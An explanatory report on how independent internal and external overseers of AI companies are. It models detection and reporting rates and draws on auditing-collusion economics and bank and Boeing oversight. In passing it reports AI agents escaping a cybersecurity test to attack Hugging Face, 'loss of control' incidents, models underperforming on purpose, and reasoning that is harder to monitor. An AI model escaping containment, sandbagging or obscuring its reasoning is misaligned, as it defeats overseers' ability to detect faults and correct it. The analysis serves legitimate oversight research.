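# Internal and external oversight of AI development teams: how independent each is and what its findings are worth

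## Who checks an AI development team, and what independence means

AI companies repeatedly decide whether a system is safe enough for more training, use by their own staff, or release to the public. Most of the evidence for those decisions comes from the development team, the people who build, train and release the system. Oversight means checking that evidence and how the team behaves. An overseer may test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, try to get round the safeguards against such misuse, or compare what the company does with what it has promised. Some overseers work for the same company as the team, while others come from a nonprofit laboratory, a consulting firm, a government body or a court.

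The people who know most about an AI development team's work also depend most on that team. A safety engineer inside the company can read the training logs, remember which test gave an odd result last month, and ask the colleague who wrote the code about it, but the company also pays that engineer and decides on promotions. An outside researcher risks less by reporting an unwelcome finding but also sees less, perhaps one version of the model for a week or two, with few records of how the team made it. In its account of outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and outsiders with independent methods and a fresh perspective.

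In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the colleagues who stayed could see how much an insider's job depends on the employer's goodwill. Outsiders depend on what the company discloses, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in an essay that September. Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily a complete one.

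A company can improve oversight by protecting insiders who report bad news or by letting outsiders see more, and a legislature can require it to do both.

### Internal, external and third-party review

*Internal oversight* is checking by people the company employs or appoints, such as a safety team or a board committee. The OpenAI staff who test new models for dangerous skills before launch are internal overseers. *External oversight* is checking by outsiders, whether the company hires them, invites them or must admit them by law. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was an external overseer when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025.

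Auditors in older industries classify reviews by the checker's relationship to the organisation. In a *first-party review*, an organisation checks itself, as Anthropic does when it writes a risk report on its own models. In a *second-party review*, the checker has dealings with the organisation and a stake in them. The standard case is a customer inspecting a supplier, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic chatbot before buying it. In a *third-party review*, the checker is neither the maker nor a customer, as when a university group probes a released model and publishes the results.

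AI companies use the term "third-party" broadly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies it to laboratories that sign a non-disclosure agreement, may accept payment from OpenAI and need the company's approval before they publish. The contract excerpts OpenAI published with the post make even the terms of the agreement confidential. Some writers on algorithmic audits would call such reviewers second-party and reserve "third-party" for people with no contract at all. Few tests of unreleased models would meet that stricter definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who give outsiders access to non-public material typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

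Not every outsider who works in a company oversees it. The Frontier Model Forum lists three jobs that outside assessors do for developers: confirming the company's own tests by repeating or reviewing them, investigating the same safety question with their own methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the company lacks. The third job is closer to contracting than to oversight. Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience for its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work.

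Brundage and colleagues set a more demanding standard for "frontier AI auditing", where "frontier" means systems no more than a year behind the best. Outsiders must have deep access to non-public information, verify the company's claims about safety and security, and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The best practice in the industry at the start of 2026 reached the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

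### Independence and what threatens it

*Independence in fact* is freedom from influences that would distort an overseer's judgment or report. An evaluator has it if she reports that a model failed a safety test even though the company will soon choose who tests its next model. *Independence in appearance* is the absence of ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt the overseer. Critics including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

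The criticism is not evidence that METR ever softened a finding, and METR's answer about money does not address the personal ties. Outsiders cannot directly observe whether an evaluator is independent in fact, so rules have to cover things they can see, such as shares, fees, other contracts and past jobs. In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter saying that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies, and no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a similar condition, that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would add a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and audit jobs, in both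 directions.

A *conflict of interest* is a stake, such as fees, shares or a hoped-for job, that an unfavourable finding would damage. An evaluator can have one even if it meets every condition in the researchers' letter. The consulting firm Accenture has one at Anthropic because it evaluates the company's models while another part of their relationship involves promoting AI tools to corporate customers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) adds that neither company's press release addressed this conflict. METR also has a stake, because it works with unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses. It has disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

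An overseer is *captured* when it has come to serve or share the outlook of those it oversees. A safety reviewer who has spent two years beside a training team, and who now begins each review by asking how to get the model out on time, is close to being captured. This can happen without a financial stake, and a captured reviewer may be sincere, so a ban on shareholding will not prevent capture.

*Access* is what an overseer may inspect, run, read and ask. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, may look at training code, data and intermediate versions of models at OpenAI, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Access can be broad in one respect and limited in another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's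 new assessors could read the company's internal messages, where employees discuss their worries. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release but got four, although a voluntary standard for evaluators lists 20 or more as often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Because the companies grant the access, an evaluator who pushes hard for more may risk losing the next engagement.

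### Nine kinds of overseer

A *hired evaluator* works from their own offices to test a model for a company, usually shortly before release, and some decline the fee. An *embedded evaluator* is employed by another body but works for a period on the company's premises and systems. Reports by either may be subject to *redaction*, the removal of material at the company's request before publication. Arrangements vary by company, but the usual ones are as follows.

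| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it can usually see | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own review | The team's managers | The company | Everything the team makes, failed attempts included | The team's managers; the public through company reports |
| Company safety team | Company executives | The company | Models, training records, test results, colleagues | The executives who decide on release; sometimes the board |
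| Internal audit | Senior management, with the board's agreement | The company | Records, procedures and staff; less of the technical work | A board committee and management |
| Board committee | The board | The company | What executives bring to it, and what it thinks to ask for | The full board; seldom the public |
| Hired evaluator | The company | The company, or the evaluator's own funders | Selected models for days or weeks, with some test results | The company; the public, often only with company approval |
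| Embedded evaluator | The company | The company, or the evaluator's own funders | Internal tools, training records and staff, within agreed limits | The company; the public, after redactions |
| Rival company | The two companies, by agreement | Each company bears its own costs | The other company's models, but little of how it made them | The other company; the public through published findings |
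| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Models that the company agrees to share, often before release | The company and the government; the public in part |
| Regulator or court | The law | Taxpayers | Whatever the law lets it demand, including documents and testimony | The company and the government; the public through filings and rulings |

From the team's own review to the embedded evaluator, the company under review chooses its overseer or has the decisive say. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies keep some influence even when the public pays for the oversight. The British and American government institutes that test AI models charge OpenAI and its rivals nothing, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements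 behind their work as voluntary, and a company can leave a voluntary agreement. Only regulators and courts can examine a company without its consent.

Rank is a poor guide to how much an overseer knows. A board committee has authority over the whole company but learns most of what it knows from the executives it supervises, so a hired evaluator with no authority may know a particular model better. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. For GPT-5, it let several groups read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. This helps evaluators notice when a model underperforms on purpose, which its final answers may not reveal.

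Rival developers have technical knowledge that few others can match. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, an exercise that OpenAI (2025) called the first of its kind. A competitor has a motive to find faults, but it may also be lenient because its own models are being tested in return.

Courts have the strongest powers but tend to act last. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, months after the incident at the centre of the case, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state has to prove these claims. Public officials can also act before anything goes wrong. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), state attorneys general had earlier secured commitments from OpenAI on safety and security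 decisions, and OpenAI's nonprofit arm kept full control in that one area when the company restructured.

### From invited tests to embedded evaluators

Outside groups first checked unreleased models at the developers' invitation. OpenAI has let such groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in March 2023, and by the time of GPT-5 in 2025 the tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory biology and hacking. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had similar but milder incidents. Amodei (2026) responded on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pledging to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days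 later Anthropic announced its first such partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included work with an external auditor or evaluator, and on 15 October Anthropic said that a METR team had begun to receive its access. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on terms that many safety researchers found much narrower than Altman's promise. Later that month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation on both audits and embedded evaluators.

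## What a clean report is worth: finding a fault and reporting it

The promises that AI companies made in late 2026 were mostly about access. Outsiders with more access should find more faults, but the public also needs to know whether they will report them. A *clean report* is a report, or a silence, from which the audience infers that the overseer found no serious fault. Its value depends on two probabilities. The *detection rate* is the chance that an overseer finds a serious fault that exists. The *reporting rate* is the chance that an overseer who has found a serious fault reports it to that audience. Shortened access to OpenAI's Astra model probably lowered SecureBio's detection rate, and OpenAI's right to approve what its testers publish could lower their reporting rate.

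### The chance that a fault remains

Let p be the chance of a serious fault before the review, d the detection rate and r the reporting rate, and suppose for now that the overseer never raises a false alarm. A clean report can then come about in three ways. The AI model may have no serious fault, which has probability 1 − p. It may have a fault that the overseer missed, with probability p(1 − d), or one that the overseer found and kept quiet about, with probability pd(1 − r). The two bad cases add up to p(1 − dr), and all three cases add up to 1 − pdr. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first sum by the second:

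chance of a serious fault after a clean report = p(1 − dr) / (1 − pdr)

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a serious fault (p = 20%). An insider with d = 0.9 and r = 0.5 finds 180 of the faults and reports 90, so 110 of the 910 clean reports (12.1%) are wrong. An outsider with d = 0.5 and r = 0.95 finds only 100 faults but reports 95 of them, so 105 of the 905 clean reports (11.6%) are wrong.

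| Overseer | d | r | Faulty models with a clean report, out of 200 | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.9 | 0.5 | 110 | 12.1% |
| Insider who can report more safely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 38 | 4.5% |
| Insider who finds every fault | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 11.1% |
| Outsider | 0.5 | 0.95 | 105 | 11.6% |
| Outsider with more access | 0.8 | 0.95 | 48 | 5.7% |
| Outsider who reports every finding | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 11.1% |

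The insider and the outsider start out almost equally useful, but their clean reports are wrong for different reasons. Of the insider's 110 wrong clean reports, 90 hid a fault the insider had found and 20 missed one. The outsider hid 5 faults and missed 100. Protecting the insider from retaliation, so that r (the chance of reporting a fault once found) rises to 0.9, cuts the remaining risk by more than half. So does giving the outsider enough access to raise d (the chance of finding a fault) to 0.8. Improving the insider's detection or the outsider's willingness to report achieves little, because the chance that a fault is both found and reported is d times r, and the lower of the two limits it.

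A clean report from the insider multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − dr, or 0.55, whatever the odds were before. Someone who thought a fault was 50% likely before the report would think it 35% likely afterwards, and someone who started at 5% would end at 2.8%. Two people can therefore read the same report, agree on how good the overseer is, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

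Other industries also have overseers who are likely to find faults but may not report them. In Japanese companies, the shareholders' meeting elects an auditor to check on management. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, describes a common view that these auditors have access to a great deal of information inside the firm, but that it is doubtful they can supervise managers objectively. He names Yamaichi Securities and Enron among the firms where auditors colluded and false information was released.

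### One finding, several audiences

An overseer's reporting rate depends on the audience. A safety engineer will usually mention a fault to her manager, may hesitate to write to the board, and will seldom go to a newspaper. Her findings may also pass through other people before they reach the board. Suppose she tells her manager about 90% of the serious faults she finds, the manager passes 70% of those to the executives, and the executives pass 80% of those to the board. The board then learns of only about half of her findings (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504), although nobody in the chain held back more than 30%. If the board makes 20% of these public, the reporting rate for the public is about 10%.

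With the same 20% starting risk, a manager who hears nothing from the engineer should still put the chance of a serious fault at 4.5%. If the board hears nothing, it should put the chance at 12.0%. For the public the figure is 18.5%, hardly better than with no review at all.

A hired evaluator's findings tend to reach only the client. An evaluator who is fully frank with OpenAI can still have a low reporting rate, r, for everyone else if OpenAI doesn't approve sharing the findings. A law that sends the evaluator's full report straight to a regulator would raise r for the regulator, even if the evaluator became no braver or more skilled.

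### When an overseer hides a finding

Let B be the value to the overseer of what the development team can give or withhold, such as a promotion, a contract or early access to the next model. Let R be the reward for reporting, q the chance that someone later discovers the concealment, and L what the overseer would lose in that case. An overseer who thinks only of her own interest hides a finding when

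B > R + qL

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer expects a promotion worth $200,000 to her if the launch goes ahead on time. The company pays nothing for bad news, so R is zero. She sees a 10% chance that her silence will be discovered, which would cost her $500,000 in lost earnings. The expected penalty is $50,000, less than the promotion is worth, so she keeps quiet. To change her mind by punishment alone, the company would have to raise the chance of discovery above 40% or the penalty above $2 million. It might be easier to have someone outside the team decide on her promotion, which lowers B.

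Acemoglu shows in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* that a monitor and the person he monitors can collude even when they cannot arrange a bribe or other side deal. The monitor must expect future benefits from a continued relationship, and the other party must have the authority to influence those benefits and be able to credibly threaten to do so. Many AI evaluators who hope to test a company's next model are in roughly this position, and the early access and free computing power METR has received are such benefits.

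In Acemoglu's model, whether the threat is credible depends on how the principal, whom both parties answer to, would interpret a disagreement between them. An AI company can drop a troublesome evaluator with little risk if its board would blame the disagreement on the evaluator's incompetence, but not if the board would see it as a sign that something is wrong with the company's AI model.

Pressure of this kind can make evaluators less likely to find faults, as well as less likely to report them, because an evaluator who would rather not know about a fault can skip the test that might reveal it and have nothing to conceal later. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish deals to misreport what a check found from deals made before the check, in which the supervisor accepts a payment not to look. They conclude that the principal can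 ignore the second kind if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That condition probably doesn't hold for advanced AI models, since testing one can take weeks of skilled work and a lot of computing power.

### How economists model a compromised auditor

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole published a model of a company with three parties: a principal who owns the business, an agent who runs it, and a supervisor who checks on the agent for the principal. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) credits him as the first to study bribes in such a hierarchy. Before then, theorists had generally assumed that auditors act in the owner's interest. In an AI company, the principal might be the board, the agent the development team, and the supervisor a safety team.

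In Suzuki's simple version, profit depends on the manager's ability plus his effort, and the owner observes only the total. A less able manager has to work harder to reach a given target, so his pay has to cover the extra effort. An able manager can pose as a less able one, reach the same target with less effort and still collect that pay. Economists call his gain an *information rent*. The owner can reduce this rent by setting a lower target for less able managers, but then loses some of what they could have produced.

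The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the manager's ability and sometimes learns nothing. She can hide proof but cannot fake it. If she gives it to the owner, the able manager loses his whole rent, so he will pay her up to that amount to stay silent. Because secret payments are awkward to arrange, each dollar he gives up may be worth only k dollars to her, where k is at most 1. To get the proof, the owner must therefore offer her at least k times the rent.

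Suppose the rent is $100,000 and k is 0.6. The owner pays the supervisor $60,000 for her proof, takes back the $100,000 and is $40,000 better off. If k is 1, the owner has to pay her the entire $100,000. Kofman and Lawarrée call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme and point out that the owner gains nothing from it. In Suzuki's version, a supervisor is most useful when she often obtains proof and when favours lose much of their value before they reach her.

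AI researchers who want to ban evaluators from doing other business with the companies they test are trying to lower k. The development team would still want a favourable report, but it would have fewer ways to reward the evaluator for one. It could still offer the evaluator a job two years later, which is why there are proposals for a cooling-off period.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares an internal auditor, who costs the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, with an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. In the paper's model, audits are imperfect because an auditor may lack good information and may also distort the report. Auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager has a lot to lose when they expose him.

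A manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer a bigger bribe to escape it, and the shareholders must then spend more to keep the auditor honest. Maximum deterrence is therefore a bad policy in the model, even if punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free. Legislators who write AI laws face a similar problem. If they double the fine for releasing a dangerous AI model, the company would give more to keep the danger out of a report, and r may fall unless the legislators also strengthen the overseer's position.

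Kofman and Lawarrée found that the shareholders' best contract may include random external audits. Having an outsider audit one model in four, chosen without warning, costs a quarter as much on average as auditing every model, and an insider who hides a fault still risks exposure. If the outsider detects half of all serious faults, her chance of exposure is one in eight. With $200,000 at stake, this deters her only if exposure would cost her more than $1.6 million. Using both kinds of auditor therefore makes sense when outsiders are too expensive to call in every time and the penalty for concealment is large enough for occasional audits to deter it.

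The argument assumes an outsider who never colludes, and an AI company that chooses its evaluators and controls their access may not have one. Kofman and Lawarrée dropped this assumption in their 1996 model, where two corruptible supervisors check each other. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied owners who cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits. They found that if the auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very severe penalties for fraud will not make auditing worthwhile. In the formula, r is then close to zero, and a clean report leaves the risk at about 20%.

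Paying for honesty also has a cost that the simple condition leaves out. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the owner cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so a reward that stops the dishonest ones from taking bribes also goes to auditors who would have refused them anyway. The owner may do better to tolerate some collusion, although the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence. Similarly, a safety team with an average reporting rate of 0.5 could be one in which half the members always report faults and the other half never do, and a bonus for reporting would be wasted on the first half.

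### False alarms and unmeasured rates

In these models, the overseer knows what she has found and chooses whether to reveal it. But bias can also be unconscious, and a reward for reporting won't lead someone to report an odd result she has sincerely concluded is harmless.

Overseers also report faults that do not exist. In Suzuki's model nobody can forge evidence, but evidence about AI systems is often ambiguous, and a test may provoke behaviour that a model would never show in ordinary use. Suppose the insider in the example raises a false alarm about one sound model in ten. Among 1,000 models she now reports 90 real faults and 80 false ones, so her alarms are right only 53% of the time. Her clean reports also become slightly less reliable. Fewer sound models receive one, so the chance that a model with a clean report is faulty rises from 12.1% to 13.3%. The greater harm may come later,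 if executives who have delayed several launches for nothing stop listening.

Large rewards can make false alarms more common. In their prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarrée warn that a supervisor who can manipulate evidence alone may frame or blackmail the agent. They rule this out by requiring the agent's cooperation in any manipulation. They also keep the reward below the agent's rent, because otherwise the two could collude to collect it and share the surplus. An AI company that paid evaluators a large sum for each "serious" fault would need someone else to judge what counts as serious.

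Oversight can also lower the starting risk p. A team that expects a competent and outspoken reviewer has a reason to fix faults before the review begins, so oversight may prevent harm even when it produces no findings. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, oversight has this kind of effect on the manager's effort, and collusion weakens the effect.

Companies and evaluators rarely measure d or r. A company could estimate detection by planting known faults in a model and counting how many its reviewers find, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Reporting is harder to test because the pressure to keep quiet comes from the development team, so the company would have to deceive that team about the planted fault too. Faults that surface after release give some indication of dr, the share that overseers both found and reported, but the public cannot tell from them whether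 an overseer missed a fault or concealed it. An investigator who can read the company's internal messages is more likely to be able to tell. Without such figures, the uncertainty is wide. If d and r could each be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, a model with a 20% starting risk of a serious fault still has a risk between 4.5% and 18.5% after a clean report.

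## How a development team influences the insiders who check it

Without measured rates, we can best judge how well insiders find and report faults by looking at how the development team can influence them. The team decides what a safety engineer sees and how long she has to look at it. Its managers may influence her pay, her promotion and whether she keeps her job. Her colleagues tend to share her beliefs about the company's purpose, and some of them are friends. A release date makes any objection more disruptive, because other people have made plans around the launch. Some of these pressures lower her detection rate, d, and others lower her reporting rate, r.

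### What the team shows, and when

A development team usually runs more tests than it writes up. Suppose it tests five versions of a model, sees one of them deceive a user, and documents only the version it means to release. A safety reviewer who reads the write-up has no reason to ask about the deception, even though further training may have hidden the tendency without removing it. The omission lowers d whether the engineers meant to mislead her or simply recorded what they thought someone would need.

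The team's design choices for the model also affect what overseers can see. Overseers read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, and they have less to read when the model writes down fewer of its steps. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, according to Mediafax. Such a design choice can lower d for every overseer, inside and outside the company. This evidence comes from an AI company, but the claim that AI teams also selectively withhold records from their own safety colleagues is an inference from how such teams work.

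Time and computing power also limit what reviewers can detect. A reviewer who gets a model two days before a decision will run fewer tests than one who gets it two weeks before. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, resigned in 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike's complaint is one side's account of a dispute over resources, but whoever allocates computing power at an AI company influences how much its safety staff can test.

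Managers can also narrow the question they ask a reviewer. If they ask her to confirm that a model meets a checklist, she may never test for a danger missing from the list. It is less clear that the wording of the question changes her judgment once she has all the facts, and an experiment with accountants gives some reason to doubt it.

### Working for one side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical problems to which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company behind the accounts had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. None had to justify their answers to anyone. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the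 investor.

If the accounting had been improper in every case, this would mean that d fell from 0.79 to 0.71. With a 20% starting risk and an overseer who reports everything she finds, the chance of a fault after a clean report would rise from 5.0% to 6.8%. The effect is modest, but a single sentence about an imaginary client produced it. The experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from auditors being too strict on the investor's behalf. The researchers also varied whether the auditors first judged the company's figures or first worked out their own, and the order made no significant difference.

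A second experiment tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an agent. The agents first commented on their own client's valuation in a report that both clients saw. They were then told to give the experimenter a private valuation that was as impartial as possible. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had put on the company.

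The bias persisted in the agents' private valuations: the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role might have influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their figure by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' value.

How the agents were paid had no significant effect on the private valuations. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for extra money that the client could award afterwards. But with only 56 agents across the three pay schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a few dollars are a poor proxy for career incentives.

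A third experiment, again with 112 people, tested whether closeness to the client mattered. All agents received a fixed fee. Some never met their client, some sat beside the client in near silence, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The agents' private valuations again favoured their own side, at $16.5 million for the sellers' agents and $11.3 million for the buyers'. Closeness had no significant effect, though years of shared work may have more influence than a few minutes' talk about home towns and hobbies. Agents were also overconfident: 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' value, but only 25% of agents were that close.

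These results mainly concern detection, because someone whose judgment has shifted may sincerely see no fault. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this gradual change "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Extending this from accounting to AI safety is an inference, but the agents' position resembles that of a safety employee who helps write the public case for a launch and must then judge privately whether the model is ready. A company could give those two jobs to different people.

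### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank supervisors have long worked in the same buildings as the people they check. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US regulator responsible for more than 1,300 institutions with $12 trillion in assets, has stationed examiners in the offices of the largest banks. The government pays these examiners, so a bank cannot cut their salaries or dismiss them. If they still come to share the bank's outlook, the cause must lie elsewhere, in daily contact, friendships or the hope of a later job.

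The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has looked into this danger several times. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) reported that the Federal Reserve had not finished its framework for managing risks such as capture, and that this might limit its ability to control them. GAO then reviewed the policies and examination papers of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and made nine recommendations. The OCC appeared to agree with one, disagree with five and take no position on three, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019).

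One common remedy is to rotate the people who do the checking. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate the supervisors who manage large-bank cases every five years, whereas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation could leave them with the same bank for much longer. GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate them too, to limit close relationships with bank managers. It also noted that the OCC records disagreements between examiners and their superiors, which makes it harder for a superior to suppress an examiner's finding.

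The inquiries give good reason to take capture seriously, but they concern rules and procedures and do not compare how many problems resident and visiting examiners miss. They therefore cannot show how much d or r falls when an overseer moves in. Regulators have also disagreed about whether to accept the risk. Around the time of the 2017 report, the head of the OCC dropped a plan to move examiners out of the large banks' offices, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. The same article describes a former Goldman Sachs employee who admitted illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed. Rotation only partly reduces the danger that examiners will pass supervisory information to friends at banks.

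There is little direct evidence on friendship and shared belief inside AI companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer noted that several employees known for their concerns about safety, including Leike, appeared not to have signed. A majority this large shows how isolated a dissenter at the company could be, but not that loyalty changed anyone's technical judgment. Staff may also have signed for reasons other than loyalty, including the value of their shares.

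### Pay, promotion and release dates

Managers' control over pay and promotion mainly lowers r. Owning shares gives an engineer another motive to keep quiet, since bad news about a model can reduce their value. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo said when he left OpenAI in 2024 that he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future, but few employees are likely to do the same.

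Dismissal is the harshest form of this control. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on Leike's team. Aschenbrenner claims that the leak was a pretext and that he was dismissed for taking security concerns to the board, which Mowshowitz finds credible on his blog thezvi. Such cases may occur because companies use their confidentiality rules to get rid of critics, or because people who want more outside scrutiny are more likely to break those rules.

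A release date lowers both rates. It shortens the time for testing, which lowers d, and makes objections more disruptive, which lowers r. An engineer who asks for another week of tests well before the launch delays a plan. If she asks the day before, she can upset customers, investors and several hundred colleagues, so she will need to be much surer of her finding before she speaks up.

The best evidence on this comes from Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that the company's aircraft meet FAA requirements. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of these *authorised representatives* said they had experienced "undue pressure". The New Daily (2020) reported this figure from the House of Representatives transportation committee's investigation of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

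Business Insider reported that respondents named workload and schedule as major causes of the pressure. More than 80% also said they were confident they could address concerns about it. According to Bloomberg, the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, and Congress received it from an individual rather than through Boeing's formal handover of documents. The survey recorded what employees felt, and a representative may feel pressure and still refuse to sign, so the 39% who reported pressure did not necessarily give in to it.

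To illustrate what such a figure could mean, suppose that representatives under pressure report half of the serious faults they find and the others report 95%. The average reporting rate, r, is then about 0.77. If representatives detect 90% of faults and the starting risk is 20%, a clean report leaves a 7.0% chance of a fault, twice the 3.5% that would remain if nobody felt pressure.

The committee's investigators also documented several cases in which authorised representatives, who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, failed to disclose important information to the agency. In some instances, according to AirInsight, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on the staff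 who did this work, Claims Journal (2020) reported.

Evidence of launch pressure in AI companies consists mostly of complaints and allegations. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. California's lawsuit, quoted by ITPro, makes a similar charge against the company's internal culture. But launches do not always take priority. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had paused some of its model work, and twenty Democratic members of the House asked Altman to maintain the pause until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked him to protect whistleblowers, because OpenAI had by then dismissed Korbak and two of his colleagues.

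### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni co-led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve their ability to read models' reasoning. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, they feared that new model designs would make the reasoning unreadable. Balesni and others wrote a proposal asking companies to agree not to build such models. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction published by Hindustan Times.

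Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outsiders could not see the company's intellectual property. METR eventually got six days of access. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

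On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set messages to an outside researcher to disappear. About a week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

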